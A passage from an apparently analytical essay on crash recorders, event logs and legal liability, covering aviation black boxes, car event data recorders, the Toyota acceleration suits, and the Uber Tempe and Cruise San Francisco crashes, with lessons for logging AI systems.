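Airlines seem mostly to have installed the crash recorders that the rules required. A 1972 rule required many more measurements, but only on types of aircraft approved after September 1969, so an airline could still buy a new Boeing 737 with a recorder that met the 1957 standard. The NTSB and its predecessor spent thirty years urging upgrades. According to Grossi, the regulator, by then called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing.

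In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. In 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. The NTSB wrote in 1995 that neither recorder had provided the necessary information about the positions of the control surfaces. Investigators took years to conclude that the rudder had caused both accidents. Each airline had a strong interest in showing that the aircraft was at fault rather than its pilots, and better recorders might have let it do so within weeks. Evidently that interest was not enough to make either airline buy them in advance.

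Airlines record far more than the law requires when the data help them run their fleets. Many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which can store more than 2,000 measurements, whereas a 1997 American rule required crash recorders on new airliners to store 88. Manufacturers do not build quick access recorders to survive a crash, and regulators usually do not require them. Airlines use the data for maintenance and to spot risky flying. This fits the logging model, in which a company may keep a log because it is useful in operations, even if it does not help the company in court.

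### What pilots received in return

Pilots had more to fear from the recorders than airlines did, because a recording could end a pilot's career. In 1960 the Australian pilots' union said it would object to "a spy flying alongside the pilot". Warren had anticipated this objection. The recorder used a two-minute loop, so by the time the crew had taxied in after a normal flight, it would have recorded over everything they said in the air.

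American regulators chose a recording length of 30 minutes. They let each airline decide whether to fit a device for erasing the whole recording, provided the device stopped working on impact. The 1964 rule also barred the agency from using recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It could offer no protection in lawsuits, because the agency "cannot, of course, bind the Courts".

In Australia, pilots at first relied on what Sear calls a gentleman's agreement. In February 1983 a man hijacked a domestic flight, and the police wanted the voice recording to prove that he had been in the cockpit. The airline refused to hand it over, so the police seized it with a warrant. The pilots' union then authorised its president to tell every Australian pilot to switch off the recorder if anyone decoded the tape, but the police were unable to do so.

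The following year, Australia's Parliament prohibited the use of voice recordings to discipline crew members or as evidence in criminal proceedings against them. A court can still order the use of a recording in a civil case against anyone other than a crew member, including the airline.

### What a court may hear

Congress has since restricted the use of recordings in American courts as well. Section 1114(c) of Title 49 forbids the NTSB to publish a cockpit recording but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or along with most of its other factual reports.

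Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code limits discovery. A litigant who wants more than the published transcript must convince a judge that the published part is not enough for a fair trial and that the rest is necessary. The judge reviews the material in private before deciding, and may then allow discovery of the recording, or of more of the transcript if there is no recording. The court must keep the material confidential and limit its use to that case.

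These limits apply only to voice and video recorders. Claimants can seek flight data through ordinary discovery, so the law protects a machine's event log much less than its operators' conversations.

Section 1154 also bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a suit for damages. *Definitions* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines that report as the one containing the agency's determinations, including the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are admissible. A claimant can therefore use a factual report to show the jury how fast the aircraft was descending, but needs an expert witness to argue why it was descending at that speed.

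The bar on reports dates back to at least 1958, but Congress did not add the provision on recordings until 1982, after American airlines had been flying with voice recorders for about 16 years. This protection in damages suits therefore cannot explain why American pilots first accepted recording. The 30-minute loop and the regulator's promise not to punish pilots are more likely explanations.

International rules have a similar aim. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these standards, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. The standards also call for countries to keep voice recordings and witness statements out of other proceedings unless a competent authority, such as a court, decides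 that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to current and future investigations.

That leaves countries wide discretion. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) records a complaint from the Independent Pilots Association, an American union, that other countries use voice recordings to treat accidents as crimes.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

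The NTSB depends on technical experts from the companies it investigates. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose people or products were involved in an accident to supply these experts. The FAA always takes part, and after an airliner crash the other parties usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine manufacturers, and the pilots' union. NTSB rules exclude lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The experts sign a statement that they are not taking part in order to prepare for litigation.

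The NTSB is too small to employ specialists in every aircraft and engine, and it often needs the manufacturer's help to interpret the data. But its party system lets likely defendants see evidence months before the injured people's lawyers do, and propose findings that suit them. The parties partly check one another, since an airline benefits if the manufacturer is found at fault, and vice versa. The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company shared details with reporters.

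Litigants cannot use the final report in damages suits, so a company risks somewhat less by being frank with investigators. It still risks a good deal, because claimants can use the factual reports and demand the company's own documents.

### Reports that nobody has to make

Crash recorders are little help with the many mistakes that nobody investigates, so aviation also relies on voluntary reports. Since 1976, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of errors and hazards from pilots and others. The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish people unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a fine or suspension.

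Many airlines also analyse data from routine flights to find, for example, airports where crews often approach too fast. In the United States these programmes are voluntary, and the FAA has promised not to use the data to impose penalties unless somebody acted criminally or deliberately.

Federal law restricts what agencies may publish from such programmes. Under section 1114, for example, the NTSB must keep voluntarily supplied safety information confidential if it is unrelated to an accident investigation and disclosure would discourage people from supplying more. A claimant can still ask the airline for its own copy, and judges have disagreed about whether the airline may refuse. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for reports that pilots had made to the company's safety programme, but after a Comair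 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court there declined to do so.

Airlines have kept these programmes going despite the legal uncertainty, even though the files can show that a company knew of a danger. Part of the reason may be that pilots care more about discipline than damages, which the airline or its insurer pays. The airline also gets warnings it could not easily get otherwise.

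### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

A mandate can be slow to change. Both recorders on Swissair flight 111 stopped nearly six minutes before it crashed off Nova Scotia in September 1998, killing 229 people. The following March, American and Canadian investigators recommended two-hour voice recorders with their own power supply. The FAA agreed within ten days but did not publish a proposal until February 2005. FlightGlobal's *Agency finally moves after sustained pressure from NTSB* put the proposal's cost to the industry at $256 million. The FAA issued the final rule, *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008), three years later.

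Two-hour recordings proved too short for accidents and near misses in which the aircraft keeps flying. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet, passing over an aircraft on the ground, before climbing away. By the time company officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the conversation. The NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and the FAA says overwritten recordings have hampered at least 14 more investigations since then. ICAO standards and European rules require 25-hour recorders on large airliners built since January 2021.

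On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency. The aircraft was about two months old, but its recorder kept only the last two hours of audio. Liability had not been enough to get a 25-hour recorder installed, even though the FAA estimates that one costs at most about $5,200 more.

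In May 2024, Congress required 25-hour recorders on airliners built from May 2025 and on existing ones by 2030. The FAA's rule of February 2026 extends the requirement to smaller new aircraft. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the lost Alaska recording also prompted an FAA safety alert in July 2026 about preserving recordings after accidents.

The longer loop weakens the original protection for pilots. A 25-hour recording may include several earlier flights unrelated to the accident. Unions and individual pilots told the FAA that crews might speak less openly, which could cause accidents, and that recordings might lead to discipline, prosecution or lawsuits. The agency replied that it is not allowed to use recordings for penalties and that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recorder once it is returned.

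Even a complete recording would probably have revealed little about the cause of the Alaska accident. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair, and somebody put it back without the four bolts that should have secured it. Boeing could find no document recording the removal. After the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight data soon showed that automatic software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, but it took congressional and criminal investigators, with access to internal messages, to establish what Boeing's staff had known about the software and told the FAA. Aviation has excellent event logs, but investigators still depend on a manufacturer's development and production records to answer questions about its conduct.

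### Cockpit video

American rules still do not require cameras in airliner cockpits. According to Grossi, the NTSB had recommended crash-protected recorders that would film the whole cockpit by 2005, but the FAA left them out of its proposal that year. Congress has restricted the use of cockpit video in court since 2000, under section 1154, before any rule required airlines to record it. Pilots still object to the cameras, perhaps because section 1154 does not bind their employers or foreign prosecutors.

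In June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power just after take-off from Ahmedabad. India's preliminary report states that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position, and that the voice recorder captured one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel and the other denying that he had. A camera would probably have shown whether anybody touched the switches. One Mile at Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*, a blog post, argues that the need for video has never been clearer. The dispute over cockpit cameras resumed in September 2026, when a pilot attacked a colleague aboard a FlyDubai 737. The aircraft lost more than 14,000 feet during the struggle, according to El Financiero's *¿Deberían los aviones tener cámaras en la cabina?* (2026).

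### Copying aviation for AI

People who want AI companies to keep better records often suggest giving AI systems a black box. Requiring an event log is probably the easiest part of aviation's approach to copy. Storing data from software is cheaper than building a device to survive a crash, and records of a robotaxi's speed and planned path raise fewer privacy problems than recordings of cockpit conversations.

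The regulator would still have to choose what to record. Five measurements seemed enough in 1957, but investigators of the 737 crashes in the 1990s had to guess at the causes because their recorders captured little more. Those investigators knew that the position of the rudder mattered, but nobody knows in advance which of a neural network's millions of internal values will matter, so a log alone is unlikely to provide an explanation.

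The limits on use are harder to copy. Flight data are open to discovery and airlines still have to pay damages, so keeping an AI company's event logs out of court would give it more protection than airlines have. An engineer who warns colleagues about a flaw before release is a closer parallel to the pilot than the company is. Protecting engineers from punishment for such warnings could make development records more candid while leaving the company liable. Chatbot logs are a separate case because the private conversations in them belong largely to customers, who may also be the claimants.

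Limits on evidence do less harm in aviation partly because strong public agencies oversee it. An airline needs the FAA's approval to carry passengers, so a rule about recorders is easy to enforce, whereas most AI products go on sale without comparable approval. The NTSB can demand evidence whether or not anybody sues, and it publishes what it finds. Without such an investigator, limits on discovery would leave injured people with less evidence, and perhaps nobody else would look for it.

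Airline crashes are also rare, so the NTSB can spend a year or more on each. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could lead to far more disputed injuries than any agency could investigate that way, and courts would have to handle most of them.

Crashes are also obvious, and a short recording loop works when a crash cuts the power and preserves the last few minutes. The loop failed in San Francisco because the aircraft kept flying and the recorder overwrote the evidence before the airline understood what had happened. A chatbot or lending model usually keeps running after it causes harm too, and months may pass before anybody connects it to an injury, so a useful log would have to last much longer than 25 hours.

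## Car crash recorders and the Toyota acceleration suits

A car's event data recorder (EDR) keeps a much shorter log than an aircraft's recorders. It is usually part of the computer that fires the airbags, which holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and continually overwrites them. If an airbag deploys, or the car's speed changes sharply enough to pass a set threshold, the computer copies the data to permanent memory. The log typically covers the five seconds before impact, with speed, throttle position and braking sampled twice a second. It also records the force of the crash, the timing of the airbags and whether the driver wore a seat belt.

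A car's crash recorder may store no data when the car hits a pedestrian, because the impact barely slows the car. For this reason, safety groups and insurers have asked NHTSA to change the recording threshold.

### Why carmakers fitted recorders

*Recording Automotive Crash Event Data*, a 1999 paper by Chidester, Hinch and other engineers at NHTSA and General Motors (GM), traces the recorder back to GM's first airbags in 1974. Those airbags used fuses to show that the system had ordered a deployment. From 1994, GM's airbag computer also stored the change in speed during a crash and the state of the driver's seat belt. Some 1999 models also recorded data from the five seconds before impact. The computer had 512 bytes of permanent memory for data.

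Engineers used these records to diagnose faults. When airbags on one type of car went off for no apparent reason, the stored data showed jolts lasting 20 milliseconds or less, far shorter than a crash. The engineers worked out that stones were hitting the underside of the car, and made the sensor less sensitive.

GM also appears to have valued the data in court. Chidester and colleagues list "alleged defects & litigation" and unintended acceleration among its uses. GM told reporters that its recorder was used only for aggregate crash research, according to a Wired News story reposted in ACLU's *Are Vehicle "Black Boxes" a Black Hole for Privacy?* But in a 2004 Buick owner's manual, GM reserved the right to use crash data in its "defense of litigation". In *Bachman v. General Motors*, which GM won, an Illinois driver claimed that an airbag had gone off by itself and caused a crash. *The Admissibility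 of EDR Evidence in Civil and Criminal Cases* describes how GM brought in several engineers, some from its supplier, to persuade the court to admit the recorder data.

The data often helps a carmaker. In one early case, a Chevrolet Malibu ran under the back of a parked truck. Investigators estimated that the car lost 23 mph in the impact and believed that the driver was wearing a seat belt. The recorder showed that the car lost about 50 mph and that the driver was not wearing a belt.

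GM's in-house lawyers apparently asked the company not to install recorders because they worried about how the data would be used in litigation. Plaintiff Magazine's *Beware the black box* (2013), an article for claimants' lawyers, reports that a GM airbag engineer testified to this, but it names no case, so the story is hard to check. If it is true, GM sided with its engineers and installed the recorders anyway.

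A similar worry came up in a test of about 700 cars that called for help automatically after a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2001), which reports the findings of a working group of regulators, carmakers and researchers, describes concern that litigants would subpoena the data. One suggestion was that future systems should not save anything that people could use against drivers.

Recorders spread anyway. Fewer than 10% of vehicles had one in 1994, and 64% of new models did by 2005, according to CLM, an insurance trade magazine. NHTSA puts the share at 99.5% for 2021 models. The logging model predicts this spread, because drivers rather than carmakers are at fault in most crashes. But the spread is a weak test of the logging model, because the airbag computer already had the sensors and the extra memory cost very little.

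### Who could read the data

At first, only the manufacturer could read a recorder. NHTSA's investigators had to remove the device and send it to GM, or wait for GM to send somebody to the wreck. This changed for GM cars in March 2000, when Vetronix launched a tool that anyone could buy (Correia, Iliadis and colleagues, *Utilizing Data from Automotive Event Data Recorders*). GM had chosen Vetronix to develop the tool.

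In *Use of Event Data Recorder (EDR) Technology for Highway Crash Data Analysis*, Gabler, Gabauer and colleagues (2004) found that GM and Ford had published their recorders' data formats, but most other carmakers treated theirs as proprietary. Many industry experts would discuss their companies' designs only if the researchers did not name the companies.

Even the public tool translated only part of the data. Plaintiff Magazine complained in 2013 that the tool left out most fault codes, which could show whether the sensors had been working. To translate the rest, a lawyer needed the manufacturer's code books, which were available only if the manufacturer was a party to the suit, so when one driver sued another, neither side could fully check a log that might decide the case.

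### A standard for optional recorders

In 1998 and 1999 NHTSA received two petitions to make crash recorders compulsory. It refused both because carmakers were already fitting recorders voluntarily. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) instead created 49 CFR Part 563, a standard that applies only to cars whose makers choose to install a recorder. It requires 15 kinds of data in a common format, and the data must survive standard crash tests. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for downloading the data is on sale. The standard took full effect in September 2012. That December NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, but it withdrew the proposal in 2019 because nearly every new car had one. A 2015 law makes the data the property of the car's owner or lessee, though courts can still order its release.

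The standard set a minimum of five seconds of data from before the crash, and some companies treated that as enough. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), some 2007 Fords could store more than 20 seconds of data in the engine computer, although it had no backup power and didn't meet the crash-survival requirements. Ford later replaced this with a compliant recorder that kept five seconds, while GM voluntarily went up to eight.

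Five seconds of data is often too little. A study for NHTSA found that recorders missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of the rear-end crashes it examined. Congress had told the agency in 2015 to work out the right length, and the 2024 rule requires 20 seconds of data, sampled ten times a second, for cars built from September 2027. NHTSA estimated the extra cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder.

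Carmakers replied that some might have to switch their recorders off until they could redesign them. NHTSA dismissed this concern in 2024, but its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) accepted it and postponed the change. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Because the recorders are optional, the industry could threaten to stop recording, and NHTSA had no easy way to respond.

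### Toyota's recorders and source code

In August 2009 an ill-fitting floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal of a Lexus near San Diego, and all four people in the car died. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles over floor mats and sticking pedals. Many other drivers reported sudden acceleration and blamed the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the throttle opens based on the pedal's position.

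Toyota's recorders might have settled some of these disputes, but hardly anyone outside the company could read their data. The Associated Press reported in March 2010 that Toyota had often refused to give recorder data to crash victims and had only one laptop in the United States that could decode it. Toyota said its reading software was still a prototype.

NHTSA began to obtain the data that year. In more than half of the 58 crashes it examined, the recorder showed no braking, which suggested that drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. This is good evidence against many of the claims, but not all. These recorders mostly store what the car's other computers send them, so if the throttle software has failed, the log may be wrong too.

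NHTSA also asked NASA engineers to examine the throttle system, including its source code, the program as engineers write it. In February 2011, after about ten months, NASA reported that it had found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the high-speed incidents. It added that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

Claimants' lawyers obtained the source code through discovery, under a strict confidentiality order. Michael Barr, a software engineer who worked for them, later described reading it in a guarded room with no internet access, where visitors could not carry paper in or out.

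A jury first heard Barr's findings in October 2013, in the Oklahoma case *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped up as she left a highway in 2007. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr testified that one software task controlled the throttle and also ran several of the checks meant to catch a failure. If a single bit of memory changed by accident, the task could stop, leaving the throttle open and the checks disabled while the engine kept running. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in tests on Camrys, the throttle could stay open. Philip Koopman, a software safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that Toyota's design fell short of accepted practice.

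Barr could not show that this had happened in Bookout's car, because such an error disappears from memory when the engine is switched off. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had reproduced the failure without deliberately introducing it. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed for punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury set an amount for those.

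The verdict does not settle the engineering question. Barr had longer to study the code than NASA, and testified that NASA had wrongly believed the Camry's memory had hardware protection against such errors. But NASA worked for neither side, and the confidentiality order prevents other engineers from checking Barr's full report. Two weeks before the Oklahoma verdict, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota in another fatal Camry crash. That case was about the lack of a system that lets the brake override the accelerator.

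Also in October 2013, the federal judge overseeing the combined acceleration suits ruled that a Georgia driver's claim could go to a jury even though the experts could not identify the exact software fault. A carmaker that expects such rulings has more reason to build software that records its own failures.

### The settlements and the federal penalty

Toyota had already agreed in December 2012 to a settlement worth more than $1 billion with owners who said the scare had reduced the value of their cars. After the Oklahoma verdict, it began negotiating settlements of several hundred injury and death claims, without admitting a defect in the throttle system. The suits had made Toyota's software legible to a handful of experts, but because of the settlements, few juries would hear from them.

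The lawsuits did less to make the recorders' data accessible. Toyota would have had to sell a tool for reading it by 2012 anyway, because NHTSA had written that requirement in 2006, before the scandal.

In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay a $1.2 billion penalty to avoid prosecution for wire fraud. The charge was that it had misled the public about floor mats and sticking pedals, and did not involve software. The facts Toyota admitted are among the clearest evidence of a company avoiding development records. To keep the problem from the regulator, NHTSA, it cancelled a planned change to the sticking pedal in October 2009 and told staff not to put anything about the cancellation in writing. Written records of the cancellation would have been just as useful to claimants.

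### Recording who was driving

After a crash in a car that drives itself for part of a journey, the driver may blame the system and the manufacturer may blame the driver. An ordinary recorder may not show whether the system or the driver was responsible.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. It requires a separate log of every time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and the log must hold at least 2,500 entries, which is about six months of use.

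Germany had already passed a similar rule in 2017. Under its Road Traffic Act, a car with a highly automated system must record the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The normal retention period is six months, or three years if the car has been in an accident. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must arrange for the data to go to anyone else who needs it to bring or defend a claim. A 2021 law requires driverless vehicles to record much more, including speed, weather conditions and commands from outside the vehicle.

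Even before Germany adopted these rules, the keeper was strictly liable for injuries the car caused, up to a cap, and had to carry insurance, so a victim could usually be paid without proving who was driving. Who was driving still matters to the driver, who is presumed to be at fault and can use the log to show otherwise, and to the keeper's insurer, which may want to recover its money from the manufacturer. The German government also wanted to stop drivers from simply blaming the system.

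The manufacturer, rather than any of these people, designs the car, and anyone bringing a claim against it would first need a log showing that its system was in control. Strict liability on the keeper therefore creates demand for a log but gives the manufacturer little reason to supply one. Making the manufacturer strictly liable would not necessarily solve this, because the manufacturer could still save money by leaving it unclear whether the system had been switched on.

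An ordinary crash recorder mainly documents what the driver did, and American carmakers installed it without a mandate. They have less to gain from recording that their own software was driving. Part 563 does not require them to record this, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to add that requirement. It said the question belonged in a separate rule, which it might have to consider if the United States votes for a global standard now under negotiation.

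## The Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco

Carmakers may have little to gain from recording that their software was driving, but a company still developing a self-driving car needs such data to improve the car. When one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators had a far more detailed event log than an ordinary crash recorder keeps.

Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018. An Uber employee in the driver's seat, called the operator, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk when the car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

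### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of that kind of object. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
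|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

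Most times the software gave Herzberg a new label, it treated her as a new object with no record of past movement and predicted that she would stay still. If a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have treated her as intending to cross, because she was away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted the crossing from her movement.

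The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited the system's braking to about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. At 43 mph, stopping within that limit takes nearly 90 feet, and Herzberg was about 75 feet ahead. In an emergency the software also suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently, and it expected the operator to take over if the danger was real. But the system gave the operator no warning during that second.

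When the second was up, the software still could not prevent the crash without exceeding its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors.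 But Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, recreated the crash on a track with an unmodified car, which either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

### Logs, documents and interviews

The timeline comes from Uber's event log. Investigators could partly check it because the Volvo's factory-fitted computers had separately recorded the seconds around the impact. The two records matched on the car's motion, but the factory data could not show how Uber's software had labelled Herzberg, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber for that information.

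The log shows the labels changing, but understanding why that mattered requires knowing how the software was designed. Investigators had to learn from Uber that a new label erased the object's history and that the one-second delay was deliberate. The NTSB reached its findings without explaining why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. It treated such mistakes as predictable in an unfinished system and asked how Uber had prepared for them. Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge AI developers in much the same way.

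Most of the evidence about the operator came from other recordings. Video from a camera facing her showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. A phone there would have been out of the camera's view, but records that the police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it.

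The NTSB relied much more on documents and interviews for its findings about the company. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. Operators said in interviews that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained them for this, even though its software did not account for it.

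Some of the most damaging evidence was Uber's lack of records. Uber said its managers spot-checked video of operators, but it could not document how often. Its files showed that it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018 and had dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a reward for her performance a few months before the crash.

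In December 2018 the news site The Information published another development record, an email that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, had sent to Uber executives and lawyers five days before the crash. Miller warned that the cars were having too many accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The NTSB report does not mention the email. The email could have been important evidence for punitive damages in a lawsuit.

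### How Uber's data became public

Arizona did not require Uber to keep any of these logs. The state had no application process for companies testing with an operator on board, and Uber had filed nothing with it. Uber recorded the data because it was developing the software, and its engineers regularly reviewed video from the car's 11 driving cameras. The camera facing the operator belonged to a separate system for monitoring the fleet. Nothing in the NTSB report suggests that liability led Uber to record more or less data. As with airlines' quick access recorders, the data was useful enough to the company that it recorded it without being required to.

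Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data covering all 39 minutes the car spent on public roads, and built a playback of the sensor readings at the investigators' request. It took part in the investigation as a formal party, as manufacturers do after air crashes. The NTSB could have demanded the data anyway, and Uber badly needed to regain permission and public support for testing.

Cooperation also carried less legal risk than it might seem. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, so the most obvious claims were resolved long before the NTSB published its final report. The family could not have used that report in court anyway. Uber also told investigators how it had fixed the software, and that in a simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. A claimant might want to use this to show that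 a safer design was feasible, but American courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of negligence.

The settlement quickly compensated some of the family, but it ended their claim before discovery could produce any evidence. The public learned from a 20-month federal investigation how the software had failed.

Within days of the crash, Tempe police released the first recording, a short and misleading clip in which Herzberg seems to emerge from near darkness. The police chief said the collision would have been hard to avoid. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better than the video suggested. In a test that week, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

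### Blame for the operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of precautions against inattention as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because of drug use, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

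Prosecutors distinguished more sharply between Uber and the car's operator. In March 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for charging Uber, and gave almost no reasons. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

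Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The Tempe logs could easily be used to blame the car's operator in this way. They recorded her glances to a tenth of a second, but contained nothing about the decision to put her in the car alone. The prosecutor cleared Uber eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company.

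The logs shifted blame to the operator, and on one important point that was justified. Without them, people might have believed her statement that she had been using the work tablet, and the crash would have looked like the result of a task Uber had given her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

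But the same data also hurt Uber. The dark video had made Herzberg look mainly responsible, until the log showed that the car had tracked her for more than four seconds before it recognised the danger. The video of the operator also showed what Uber's managers would have seen if they had checked. Research consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so the NTSB regarded the operator's distraction as typical and thought Uber should have planned for it. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

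The logs are only part of the reason that the operator alone was convicted. Prosecutors can much more easily build a criminal charge from evidence against one person on one evening than from evidence of many decisions by many managers. A negligence suit is better suited to evidence about the managers, but Uber had settled the most likely suit.

### From self-assessments to crash reports

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. These would give the regulator a kind of development record before anyone got hurt. NHTSA already invited companies to write one, but only 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The assessments varied greatly in detail, and NHTSA did not publish any evaluation of them.

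The NTSB also asked Arizona to require applications from companies and have experts review them, and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary, but in June 2021 it issued a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. For a crash with an injury, a company had to file a first report within a day and an update after ten days. NHTSA could then learn more about crashes, but not about how a company had managed risk beforehand. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by GM, violated the order in 2023.

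### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On the evening of October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco intersection, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it, leaving her with life-threatening injuries.

Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car's software was designed to move it out of traffic after a minor collision, driving up to 100 feet. The car stopped sooner because it detected something interfering with a wheel.

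The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what Cruise knew, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

Within hours, Cruise had plenty of evidence that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. A 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras captured the dragging and was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise was notified until 6:28 a.m. The company's director of systems integrity examined other data from the car, and at 3:45 a.m. he told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 employees, and senior leaders discussed it again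 at 6:45.

By then Cruise was showing journalists a shorter video that ended before the dragging. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident, and the video proved that the Nissan had hit the woman first. After learning of the dragging, Cruise's leaders decided not to correct the company's public statement or release the longer video. The communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. The public first heard of the dragging on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician.

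Cruise quickly publicised the seconds of the accident that favoured it and withheld the damaging ones, which is the selective disclosure that theory predicts.

### What Cruise told regulators

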